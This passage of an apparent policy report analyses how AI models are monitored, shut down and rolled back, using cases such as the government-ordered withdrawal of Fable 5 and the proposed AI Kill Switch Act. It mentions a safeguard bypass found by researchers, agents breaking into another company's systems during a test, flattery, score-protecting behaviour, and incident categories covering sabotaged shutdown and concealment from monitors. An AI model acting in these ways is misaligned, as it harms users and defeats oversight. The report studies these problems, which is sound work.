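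By 9 January, roughly 12 days after the backlash began, the company had limited the image tool to paying users. According to Fortune (2026), regulators in India, Malaysia and France had opened investigations or inquiries by then, and Britain's prime minister was open to banning the platform. The restriction reverted nothing. Ajder, an expert quoted by Fortune, called it a "blunt instrument" that did not address the underlying problem.

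Restricting a feature to paying customers is quick, so the decision took nearly all of the 12 days. Deleting a few lines that had come back by mistake could fix the July 2025 update, but not the image tool, which X wanted people to use.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest shutdown of a major language model with well-documented timing followed a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary on Thursday 11 June.

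The table gives the events of the next day in Eastern time.

| Time on 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and allows 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out, with the models still in service |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 p.m. | Simon Willison, a software developer, can still use Fable 5 |
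| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's test script gets its last answer from Fable 5 |
| 9:59 p.m. | The script's next request fails |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the 90-minute deadline, citing a source at Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report the same deadline and say that the Commerce Department set it. They also rely on a source familiar with Anthropic, so the two reports may not be independent. Both place the deadline before the written order, and neither describes it as part of that order. Officials made the 90-minute demand over the phone, and the figure does not measure how long the shutdown took.

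Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the government's letter as 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it concluded that it had to cut off everyone.

Anthropic announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m. Washington time on 12 June (12:50 a.m. UTC on 13 June), according to two pages on IsDown, a site that tracks outages. *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (IsDown, 2026) has a copy of the notice with its timestamp, and a list of incidents (IsDown, 2026) shows that the time is in UTC.

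The best evidence of when access ended comes from a customer, Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute and logged the result. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59. Other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later, but Axios, as well as Herrera and Nolan, also report that access ended at about 10 p.m.

The shutdown therefore took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the written order, or about nine hours from the phone call. Anthropic must have decided on it by 8:50 p.m., when the notice went up, at most three and a half hours after the written order. Carrying it out took at least 69 minutes, unless the company left the models running so that customers could finish their work.

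Anthropic also sells its models through cloud providers, so part of the shutdown depended on them. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon Web Services saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice is timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June. If that is also in UTC, Amazon posted it at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June, more than half an hour after Anthropic had announced the suspension. A company that tested only its own shutdown controls would not learn how long its resellers take to revoke access.

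A regulator relying on Anthropic's status page would have believed for over an hour that the models were off while at least one customer was still using them. Willison's script was a much better check. Officials checking compliance under the AI Kill Switch Act could start cheaply with a test account that sends a request every minute.

Customers lost the newest models but could still use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order didn't affect, at least if their own software could switch without much trouble. The error message that ended Willison's test included an instruction to switch to that model.

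Restoring the models took far longer than switching them off. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The public was without Fable 5 for about 18 days, nearly a hundred times as long as Anthropic took to switch it off. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

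Anthropic did not go back to an earlier version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes no change to the model itself. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique Amazon had found in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Much of the 18 days went on talks with the government and on reviewing the evidence. (Anthropic disputed from the start that the finding justified a withdrawal.)

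### Stopping a test

Ending an internal test, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, should be an easier decision than withdrawing a product, because no customer depends on the test. But once agents have entered another company's systems, the developer can stop them on its own machines, while the other company still has to find and close whatever access they gained. Each company also takes its own time to detect the problem, and the one that notices first may not know whom to call.

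### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have used fast automated systems for longer than AI companies have, and one of their worst failures shows how a rollback can make a fault worse. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want and lost more than $460 million. Unlike the AI systems covered in this report, the software followed fixed rules and did not learn.

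The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in its software. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the market had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

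In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which began sending orders without stopping.

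Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it switched on Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

It was reasonable to try this repair. Engineers often undo the latest change before looking for the cause, and doing so might have saved xAI several hours. But a rollback works only if the earlier version can still handle current inputs. Knight restored old code but kept sending it orders written for the new code. CodeBot's maker would risk the same kind of mismatch if it restored only the weights.

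Knight could also have noticed the problem sooner. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. The emails began about 89 minutes before the market opened, which was almost twice as long as the disaster lasted.

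Senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account immediately after 9:30. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing in the software stopped trading when the account passed it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so the person watching had to remember it. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely, and none to guide staff in a serious incident. Knight did know how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit.

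### How fast weights can reach the machines

OpenAI's rollback took about a day, but a company can replace a model's weights much faster. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published a tool called checkpoint-engine in 2025. Moonshot reports that the tool updates Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights (about a terabyte at one byte per weight), across thousands of processors in about 20 seconds.

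The tool starts from weights already in the machines' ordinary memory. It copies them in pieces to the graphics processors, which pass the pieces among themselves. Each processor then keeps the part of the model it runs. These steps overlap, so one piece loads while another is still being transferred. Moonshot built the tool for reinforcement learning, in which the machines that produce answers need new weights after each round of training and can all pause to load them.

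A company serving the public usually can't pause every machine at once, and may not want to. Suppose CodeBot runs on 1,000 machines. The company takes 5% of them out of service at a time, spends 30 seconds loading the old weights, and then watches for errors for ten minutes before starting the next batch. The 20 batches take three and a half hours, and only ten minutes of that is spent loading weights.

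Companies spend most of the time in such a rollback guarding against a second fault. How long they can take depends on the harm they are trying to end. OpenAI could take a day because the revised instructions had already reduced much of the flattery. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, the company would presumably switch everything over at once and accept some outages, or shut the model down first and restore it slowly afterwards.

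The 20-second figure also applies only if the right weights are stored nearby. A company first has to identify the older checkpoint it wants, and may then have to fetch it from remote storage. If each user has a personal adapter, the company also has a million small files to restore, although it could restore each one when its user next logs in.

### Which part took longest

Companies can respond very quickly when a fault is obvious and nobody disputes the remedy. On 21 July 2026, some requests to Fable 5 began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) shows that engineers had identified the cause nine minutes after the first public notice and had a fix in place after 28 minutes. Software counts failed requests automatically, and no one had to argue about whether they were bad. The same monitoring would not detect a flattering answer, because it produces no error code.

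The next table groups the other incidents by which part of the response took the most time. It omits the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a test rather than a service.

| Incident | Action | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Stopped an order router | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then almost none | Most of 45 minutes, including a repair that backfired | Included in the 45 minutes |
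| Tay, 2016 | Shutdown | Most of 16 hours, together with deciding | Included in the 16 hours | Probably minutes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New instructions, then rollback | About 3 days | Less than a day | Hours for the instructions, about 24 hours for the rollback |
| Grok, July 2025 | Pause, then removal of old instructions | 7 to 13 hours | 3 to 9 hours, together with the pause | Included in the 3 to 9 hours |
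| Grok images, January 2026 | Restricted a capability | Probably days | About 12 days from the start of the backlash | Probably short |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Shutdown | Up to 2 days after release | About a day, by the government and then the company | Between 69 minutes and 4 hours 38 minutes |

Noticing the problem was the slowest step for GPT-4o and probably for Grok in July 2025. With Grok's images, nearly all the delay came from deciding what to do. Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong, which counts as part of deciding. They would have needed none of that time if someone had read the emails. For Fable 5, finding the weakness and deciding how to respond each took longer than switching the model off.

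Carrying out the decision was not clearly the longest stage in any of these cases. It came closest in OpenAI's rollback, which the company chose to do slowly. All the language-model companies that restored service also had an easier job than the operator of a continually learning system would have. OpenAI went back to the previous week's version, xAI deleted a few lines, and Anthropic put the same model back behind a new filter. Tay was the only system that had been learning from the public, and Microsoft never returned it to regular service.

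## What monitoring, shutdown and rollback cost a company

Microsoft could leave Tay switched off because nobody's work depended on it. A company whose customers use a learning system every day needs to be able to bring it back. To be ready to do that, the company pays every month for saved copies, tests, spare machines and staff, even if nothing goes wrong. If it has to shut the system down or roll it back, it also loses sales, and its customers lose work.

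No company seems to have published what it costs to monitor a continually learning system and keep it ready for shutdown or rollback, or what it costs to actually shut one down or roll it back. Estimates of the first cost have to rely on prices and assumptions. The best evidence for the second comes from two withdrawals of models that did not keep learning after deployment, by OpenAI in August 2025 and Anthropic in June 2026.

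### Storing the checkpoints

Suppose CodeBot has a trillion weights, and its maker saves a checkpoint every five hours and deletes each one after 30 days. The company holds 144 checkpoints at any time. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, for a total of 288 terabytes.

Those copies are enough to serve users but not to resume learning exactly where it stopped. A common training method also keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of past updates, each taking four bytes. Saving all of this takes 14 bytes per weight, or 2,016 terabytes for the set.

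Storing the weights alone costs about $5,800 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, or $40,000 with the training state. The assumed price is slightly below Amazon's long-standing list price for standard storage in its main American regions, which starts at $23 per terabyte a month and falls to $21 for large volumes. At Amazon's prices, the monthly totals would be about $6,400 and $43,000.

The bill grows with the number of checkpoints. If the company saved one every half hour, about as often as Kuaishou's recommender updates, it would pay ten times as much. If it kept every five-hourly checkpoint for a year, with training state, it would pay about $490,000 a month. A long archive can be useful because faults can take months to trace, as when OpenAI looked for the reason its models kept mentioning goblins. A cheaper plan is to keep every checkpoint for 30 days and then one a week for the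 rest of the year. The weekly checkpoints would add only about $13,000 a month, but restoring one might lose up to a week of good learning along with the bad.

### The larger bills

Storage is one of the smaller costs. Suppose CodeBot handles a million conversations a day on 1,000 machines, each with eight processors that rent for $4 an hour. Answering users then costs about $23 million a month. The table gives rough monthly costs of readiness for a system that size.

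| Item | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Grading live conversations | 1,000 an hour at 2.5 cents each | $18,000 |
| Checkpoints with training state | 2,016 terabytes at $20 | $40,000 |
| Automated tests of every update | 144 updates, 2,000 tasks each, $1 a task | $288,000 |
| Staff on call | Ten people at $400,000 a year | $333,000 |
| Spare capacity | 5% of the processors | $1,152,000 |

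The total is about $1.8 million, or 8% of the cost of answering users, and storage accounts for about 2% of the total. Different assumptions would change these figures a lot, but storage would have to cost many times more to become the main obstacle.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors, lists the model Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a grader that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 2.5 cents per conversation. Grading 100 conversations an hour instead of 1,000 would save about $16,000 a month, but the saving would not be worthwhile because the company would take about 35 hours instead of 3.5 to notice a doubled failure rate. Grading all one million daily conversations would cost $750,000 a month and cut the time to detect a doubling in deleted databases from five months to about four days.

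A more accurate grader may also be worth a higher price. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, but an error-prone grader can need about eight times as many conversations as an accurate one to detect the same doubling. If Fable 5.1 made almost no mistakes, it would give an equally fast alarm for less money.

A company can afford to run automated tests on a new version every five hours, but not expert tests. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic and outside groups, including government bodies, spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. If CodeBot's maker spent 2,000 hours on each of the 144 updates it makes a month, it would need about 1,800 full-time testers. In practice it would have experts examine an occasional version and rely on automated tests for the rest, so most versions would reach users with weaker evidence of safety than a frozen model has.

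Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five staff, so keeping two on duty, perhaps an engineer and a manager who can approve a stop, takes about ten. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it had also moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which took them away from other work. It published no cost for either step.

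The old checkpoint fits on the machines already in use, so a rollback doesn't require a second set. But if the company switches 5% of them at a time, it needs 5% to spare or its service slows down. The spare machines can do work that can wait, such as training, so the actual cost is probably below the figure in the table.

A company with no spare computing capacity may have to rent it at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that computing power bought this way "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total computing and infrastructure spending as listed by Sacra. A company that suddenly needed to run two versions of its system side by side would be buying in the same market,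 although Anthropic wasn't preparing for a rollback.

Some of these costs aren't extra. CodeBot's maker would want tests and on-call engineers even if it cared only about outages, so most of the money is arguably already in the budget. The extra costs come from checks that serve only to catch harm users don't complain about, such as safety tests and graders that look for insecure code.

### Customers who dislike being monitored

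Monitoring can also cost sales. To investigate jailbreaks, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode earlier agreements not to keep any data from some customers. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the policy among the reasons for the company's slower growth that summer.

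The maker of a continually learning system would probably need to keep more data than the maker of a fixed one. To find the feedback that taught CodeBot to skip certificate checks, its maker would need months of customers' conversations, linked to the updates that used them. Banks and hospitals might refuse to buy a system that stores their conversations for months, or might buy only a version that doesn't learn from them.

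Safeguards that block requests annoy customers in another way. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 passed risky requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifier added for Fable 5's return flagged more harmless requests, so some people who had chosen the stronger model, which cost twice as much, got the weaker one more often.

### What the June 2026 suspension cost

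Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Nobody has published a figure for the revenue the company lost in the 18 days before Fable 5 returned, and its quarterly results show no obvious effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, so missed sales during the suspension can't explain the slowdown. A lasting loss of trust might have contributed.

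The other explanations seem stronger. Besides the rules on data, Mowshowitz cites customers' dislike of several Opus models and an impressive competitor from OpenAI. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Even a substantial loss could be too small to notice in a company's revenue, as a rough calculation shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, or $129 million a day, when it launched Fable 5. Suppose the model would have brought in a tenth of that, and every customer switched to Opus 4.8 at half the price. The company would have lost about $6 million a day, or $116 million in all, which is 1% of that quarter's revenue. The one-tenth share is invented, but the rough size of the loss suggests that a large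 company can survive losing its newest model for a few weeks if it has an older one to sell.

*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, a Reuters report that Business Standard published in October 2026, describes Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that similar government actions could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm". It also warned of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's decision in February to stop using Anthropic's models, not from the June suspension.

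Investors worried at the time. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers at home. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to put numbers on the damage. These were its forecasts on 18 June, while the models were still off:

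| Forecast | Before the suspension | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Company's value 90 days after the sale, if things went badly (10th percentile) | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch expected the suspension to leave revenue almost unchanged but to make bad outcomes worse, because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the added downside had gone. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast, so the long delay FutureSearch had considered possible did not happen.

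The suspension could have hurt Anthropic much more, but customers had had only three days to build Fable 5 into their work and could still use the older models. If the government had ordered the withdrawal of every Claude model, Anthropic would have lost nearly all of its $129 million in daily revenue, and its customers would have had no other Anthropic model to switch to.

### What it cost customers

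Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, describes businesses whose products stopped working on 12 June because requests to Fable 5 began returning errors. Some used the model to review code or analyse documents, and others had built it into services for their own customers. They had no notice period in which to switch.

Even customers who could switch models within minutes had checks to make first. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether a different model was compatible with their own policies, promises to clients, data-handling rules and any industry regulations. A hospital that has validated one model for summarising patients' notes can't assume that another model makes the same mistakes.

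Security teams lost a useful tool, and neither Anthropic nor the government bore that loss. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that a shutdown aimed at attackers also hurts defenders, who use the same models to find flaws in their own code.

Compensation seems to have been modest. Citing Forbes, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. It added that standard service agreements typically don't cover government-ordered suspensions. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, subscribers could use it within their normal plans for only a week, and TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that this was less than the company had first offered.

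Big customers have more influence. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them threatened to leave during a shutdown, the company would have to take the threat seriously.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

Replacing a model can upset people even when the service stays up. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, though businesses could still use the older model through OpenAI's programming interface. Many ChatGPT users complained on social media. Some had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded, while others missed its warm tone and described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

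OpenAI was replacing a product rather than responding to an emergency, but users' reaction still matters for safety. Some of what they loved about GPT-4o in August was close to the flattery that had led OpenAI to roll back its April update. If a system gradually learns to please people in a way that harms them, the users it affects most may object most strongly to losing it.

Continual learning would probably make these attachments stronger. A programmer who has spent six months correcting CodeBot would lose something personal in a rollback, and would have reason to complain even if the rollback removed dangerous behaviour. A company can make a rollback easier to accept by explaining what went wrong and by giving notice when the danger allows it. It can also let people keep their harmless preferences, although someone must first work out which ones are harmless.

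### Why a company might wait

A company deciding whether to stop a system over a suspected fault bears only part of the loss from either choice. If it stops the system, it loses sales and customers lose the use of the product. If it keeps the system running and the fault is real, much of the harm falls on customers and on people who have never used the product.

Suppose an alarm suggests that CodeBot is writing unsafe code. Stopping it would cost the company $2 million a day and its customers $3 million. If the fault is real, carrying on would do $20 million of harm a day, of which the company would eventually pay a fifth through lawsuits and lost business. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real. Counting everyone's costs, CodeBot should stop if

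20*p* > 2 + 3,

that is, if *p* is above 25%. The company, counting only its own, stops if

4*p* > 2,

or if *p* is above 50%. Whenever the chance is between 25% and 50%, the company saves money by waiting while others lose more than it saves. (This leaves out whatever it might learn by investigating for another hour, which can be a good reason to wait a little.)

Contracts and fallback models change the company's calculation, and not always in the same direction.

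| Change | Company's cost of stopping, per day | Company's share of the harm, per day | Company stops if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $4 million | 50% |
| It must pay customers $1 million a day for downtime | $3 million | $4 million | 75% |
| It must pay for half the harm | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| A fallback model keeps most sales | $0.5 million | $4 million | 12.5% |

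Promises to pay for downtime are common in business software, and here they make the company slower to act. Customers could avoid this by agreeing that the company owes nothing for a short stop made in good faith for safety, but they would then bear the cost of false alarms. Making the company pay for half the harm would instead lead it to stop too readily. The company would stop CodeBot at a 20% chance of a fault, below the 25% at which stopping is worthwhile overall, because it would still ignore what the stop costs its customers.

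The fallback helps most because it makes stopping cheaper for both the company and its customers. If it also cut customers' losses to $1 million a day, stopping would be worthwhile overall at any chance above 7.5%, fairly close to the company's own threshold of 12.5%. Anthropic had such a fallback in June 2026 in Opus 4.8, which was already earning it money, so it wasn't paying for idle machines. For CodeBot, the obvious choice is a frozen, fully tested release that the company keeps selling at a lower price. This release must predate the fault and have enough machines to handle a sudden rush of users.

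Customers can arrange their own fallback, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown. Sacra notes that businesses often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them. A customer who can switch to another supplier in minutes loses little during a shutdown but may never switch back, which gives the AI company another reason to delay shutting down.

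The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. That is about three times the daily loss in sales in the rough calculation for Fable 5, so obeying would have been cheaper. But the fine does nothing to make a company act on its own doubts before an order is issued.

Lawsuits give a company less incentive to prevent very large harms than the calculation suggests, because it can't pay out more than it has. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic is also unsure whether the liability limits in its contracts would be enforceable, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. That uncertainty might make it more careful, at least about harms it could afford to pay for.

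Milder measures can be costly too. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of those customers were dangerous, but a company that enforced its rules strictly would lose a lot of revenue.

The same division of costs discourages spending on readiness. The $1.8 million a month in the example comes to about $22 million a year. If that spending shortened one serious fault a year by two days, it would prevent $40 million of harm, which easily justifies the expense overall, but the company itself would save only $8 million. A manager looking for cuts would also notice that the fallback and the on-call team had done nothing visible all year.

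Some companies have broader duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty allows its directors to stop a model at a loss but doesn't specify how large a loss to accept, and they still face pressure from customers and competitors.

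### When every customer has a separate version

Costs change in two directions if each customer's CodeBot learns separately. Monitoring becomes far more expensive, while stopping a single faulty version becomes cheap.

The cost of storage depends on the size of each version. If a million users each have a 14-megabyte adapter, keeping 30 daily copies of every adapter would cost about $8,400 a month. But for a trillion-weight model, an adapter with the usual 1% as many weights would take up 20 gigabytes, and the same archive would cost $12 million a month. To avoid that cost, the company would have to use small adapters or keep far fewer copies.

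Testing is the harder problem. A daily test of 200 questions, at half a cent per question for both answering and grading, costs $1 per user, or $30 a month, which is more than the $20 a month Anthropic charges for its basic individual subscription. Grading real conversations wouldn't help much, because a user who has ten a day would need almost a year to produce the 3,500 needed to detect a doubled failure rate.

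The company could test a random 1,000 versions a day for $1,000. That would show how the average version was changing, but if one version in 10,000 had gone wrong, each day's sample would have about a 10% chance of including a faulty one. The company would use the money better by testing versions more often if they have changed a lot or can do more damage.

If the company does find a faulty version, it can remove that user's adapter without affecting other users. The user goes back to the shared model and loses some personalization, and the company perhaps has to refund one annoyed customer. This saving disappears if the fault comes from the way all the versions learn, because the company would then have to check or discard a million adapters, and every customer would lose something different.

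## When a stop or rollback should be triggered, and who decides

Removing one user's faulty adapter causes so little disruption that suspicion is enough to justify it. When the suspected fault is in weights that all users share, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a stop or rollback. That threshold is easier to agree on in advance, before anyone knows who will lose money from the decision.

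### How sure to be

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the harm that a justified stop prevents, minus what the stop itself costs. Stopping gains *pL* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

(The earlier example of CodeBot's daily costs follows the same rule. A stop there cost $5 million and prevented $20 million of harm, so *L* was $15 million and the threshold 25%.)

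Suppose monitoring suggests that CodeBot's newest update lets attackers into customers' servers. A needless shutdown would cost the company and its customers $5 million, and a justified one would prevent $105 million of harm, or $100 million after subtracting its own cost. A shutdown is therefore justified once the probability that the flaw is real reaches 5/105, or about 5%. A company that always acted at that probability would shut down needlessly about 20 times in 21, and would still be right to act. If it blames staff for each needless shutdown, they will learn to wait too long.

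A rollback should have a lower threshold than a stop because it costs less. Suppose a needless rollback costs $0.5 million in lost learning and disruption. If the fault is real, a rollback saves less than a stop, perhaps $60 million on average after its own cost, because the older checkpoint may already contain the fault. The threshold is then a 0.5/60.5, or 0.8%, probability that the fault is real.

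Having a rollback available also means that a shutdown requires a higher probability that something is wrong. Compared with the rollback, the shutdown costs $4.5 million more if nothing is wrong and is worth $40 million more if something is. The company should therefore shut CodeBot down only if that probability is above 4.5/44.5, or about 10%. Between 0.8% and 10% it should roll back, and below 0.8% it should keep CodeBot running and investigate.

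The probability that a flagged update is faulty depends on how common faults are and how accurate the check is. Suppose one CodeBot update in 500 has a serious fault, and a safety check flags 80% of the faulty updates and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 updates, the check flags 160 of the 200 faulty ones and 4,990 of the 99,800 sound ones. A flagged update therefore has a 3.1% chance of being faulty, which justifies a rollback but not a shutdown. If a second check of the same accuracy also flags it, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to 34%. That justifies a shutdown, at least until the company knows that the older checkpoint is clean.

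For a system that keeps learning, the threshold for a rollback rises the longer people take to decide, because each good update after the suspect one adds to what a rollback would discard and so increases *C*. The rule also becomes less useful as the possible harm grows. If *L* is $100 billion, the threshold for the $5 million shutdown is 0.005%, and nobody can estimate a probability that finely. For harms of that size, a company needs a standing instruction to stop whenever a specified event occurs.

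### What counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events would qualify.

| Event | What someone would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with it | Whether the system resisted or a control simply broke |
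| Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | How to add up harm spread over many customers |
| Concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Whether the system hid something or the monitor missed it |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | What the system's goal was |

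The words "has occurred" matter most for the damage clause. With $100 million at stake, the decision rule recommends stopping CodeBot at a 5% chance of a fault, but under this clause the Secretary would have to wait until the $100 million had been lost. The other three events don't require harm, so the bill could permit an early order against a system that had hidden something from its monitor, but not against one that was writing dangerous code openly and by mistake. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the framework of milder measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. It doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be that an incident has happened.

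The clause on goals could cover trivial faults and miss serious ones. Cursor's Composer asked needless questions because risky edits could lower its score, which was arguably a goal nobody intended. CodeBot's missing certificate check came from writing code that programmers accept, which is exactly what its maker trained it to do. On a literal reading, the first might be a loss of control, while the second would not count until the damage reached $100 million. (An order would still have to be proportionate, so nobody need fear a national shutdown over a chatty coding assistant.)

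One of the Act's examples of loss of control is a system that alters its "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation, which is particularly hard to apply to continual learning. When thousands of conversations gradually make CodeBot refuse less often, its safety restrictions have changed. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that change was authorised, because CodeBot's maker authorised the learning but not the result.

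*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how existing laws and incident databases define an incident, and finds no agreement on whether a near miss counts. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but it also counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

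Those definitions determine when a company must file a report. A needless report takes some staff time but does far less harm than a needless shutdown, so under the decision rule the threshold for reporting should be much lower. The AI Kill Switch Act uses "covered incident" for both. Congress could fix this by requiring reports of near misses and keeping a stricter definition for shutdown orders.

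Sidhu and colleagues also ask when one incident ends and another begins, and how to count harm spread over many people or many deployments of a model. Suppose attackers use CodeBot's flaw to take $50,000 from each of 2,000 customers over three weeks, for a total of $100 million. CodeBot updates every five hours, so it went through about 100 versions in that time. The loss is large enough to qualify only if officials treat it as one incident, rather than counting each customer or each version separately. They would then need to show that the same fault persisted through all of those versions.

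### Which version an order covers

An order under the Act would apply to a "covered technology", which means an AI system rather than a numbered version of one. Officials drafting an order against CodeBot would have to choose which versions to cover. If they named only the version that caused the incident, the order might be out of date within five hours, and the company could comply by releasing the next update. If they named CodeBot and everything trained from it, they would also ban the repaired version.

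An order could avoid both problems by naming a date. The company would have to withdraw every version that had learned from data collected after, say, 1 June, but could keep offering earlier versions that passed a specified test. Officials would need the company's training records to check this. They should probably also ask for a margin of some weeks, because Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data may have no visible effect until clean data is added to it.

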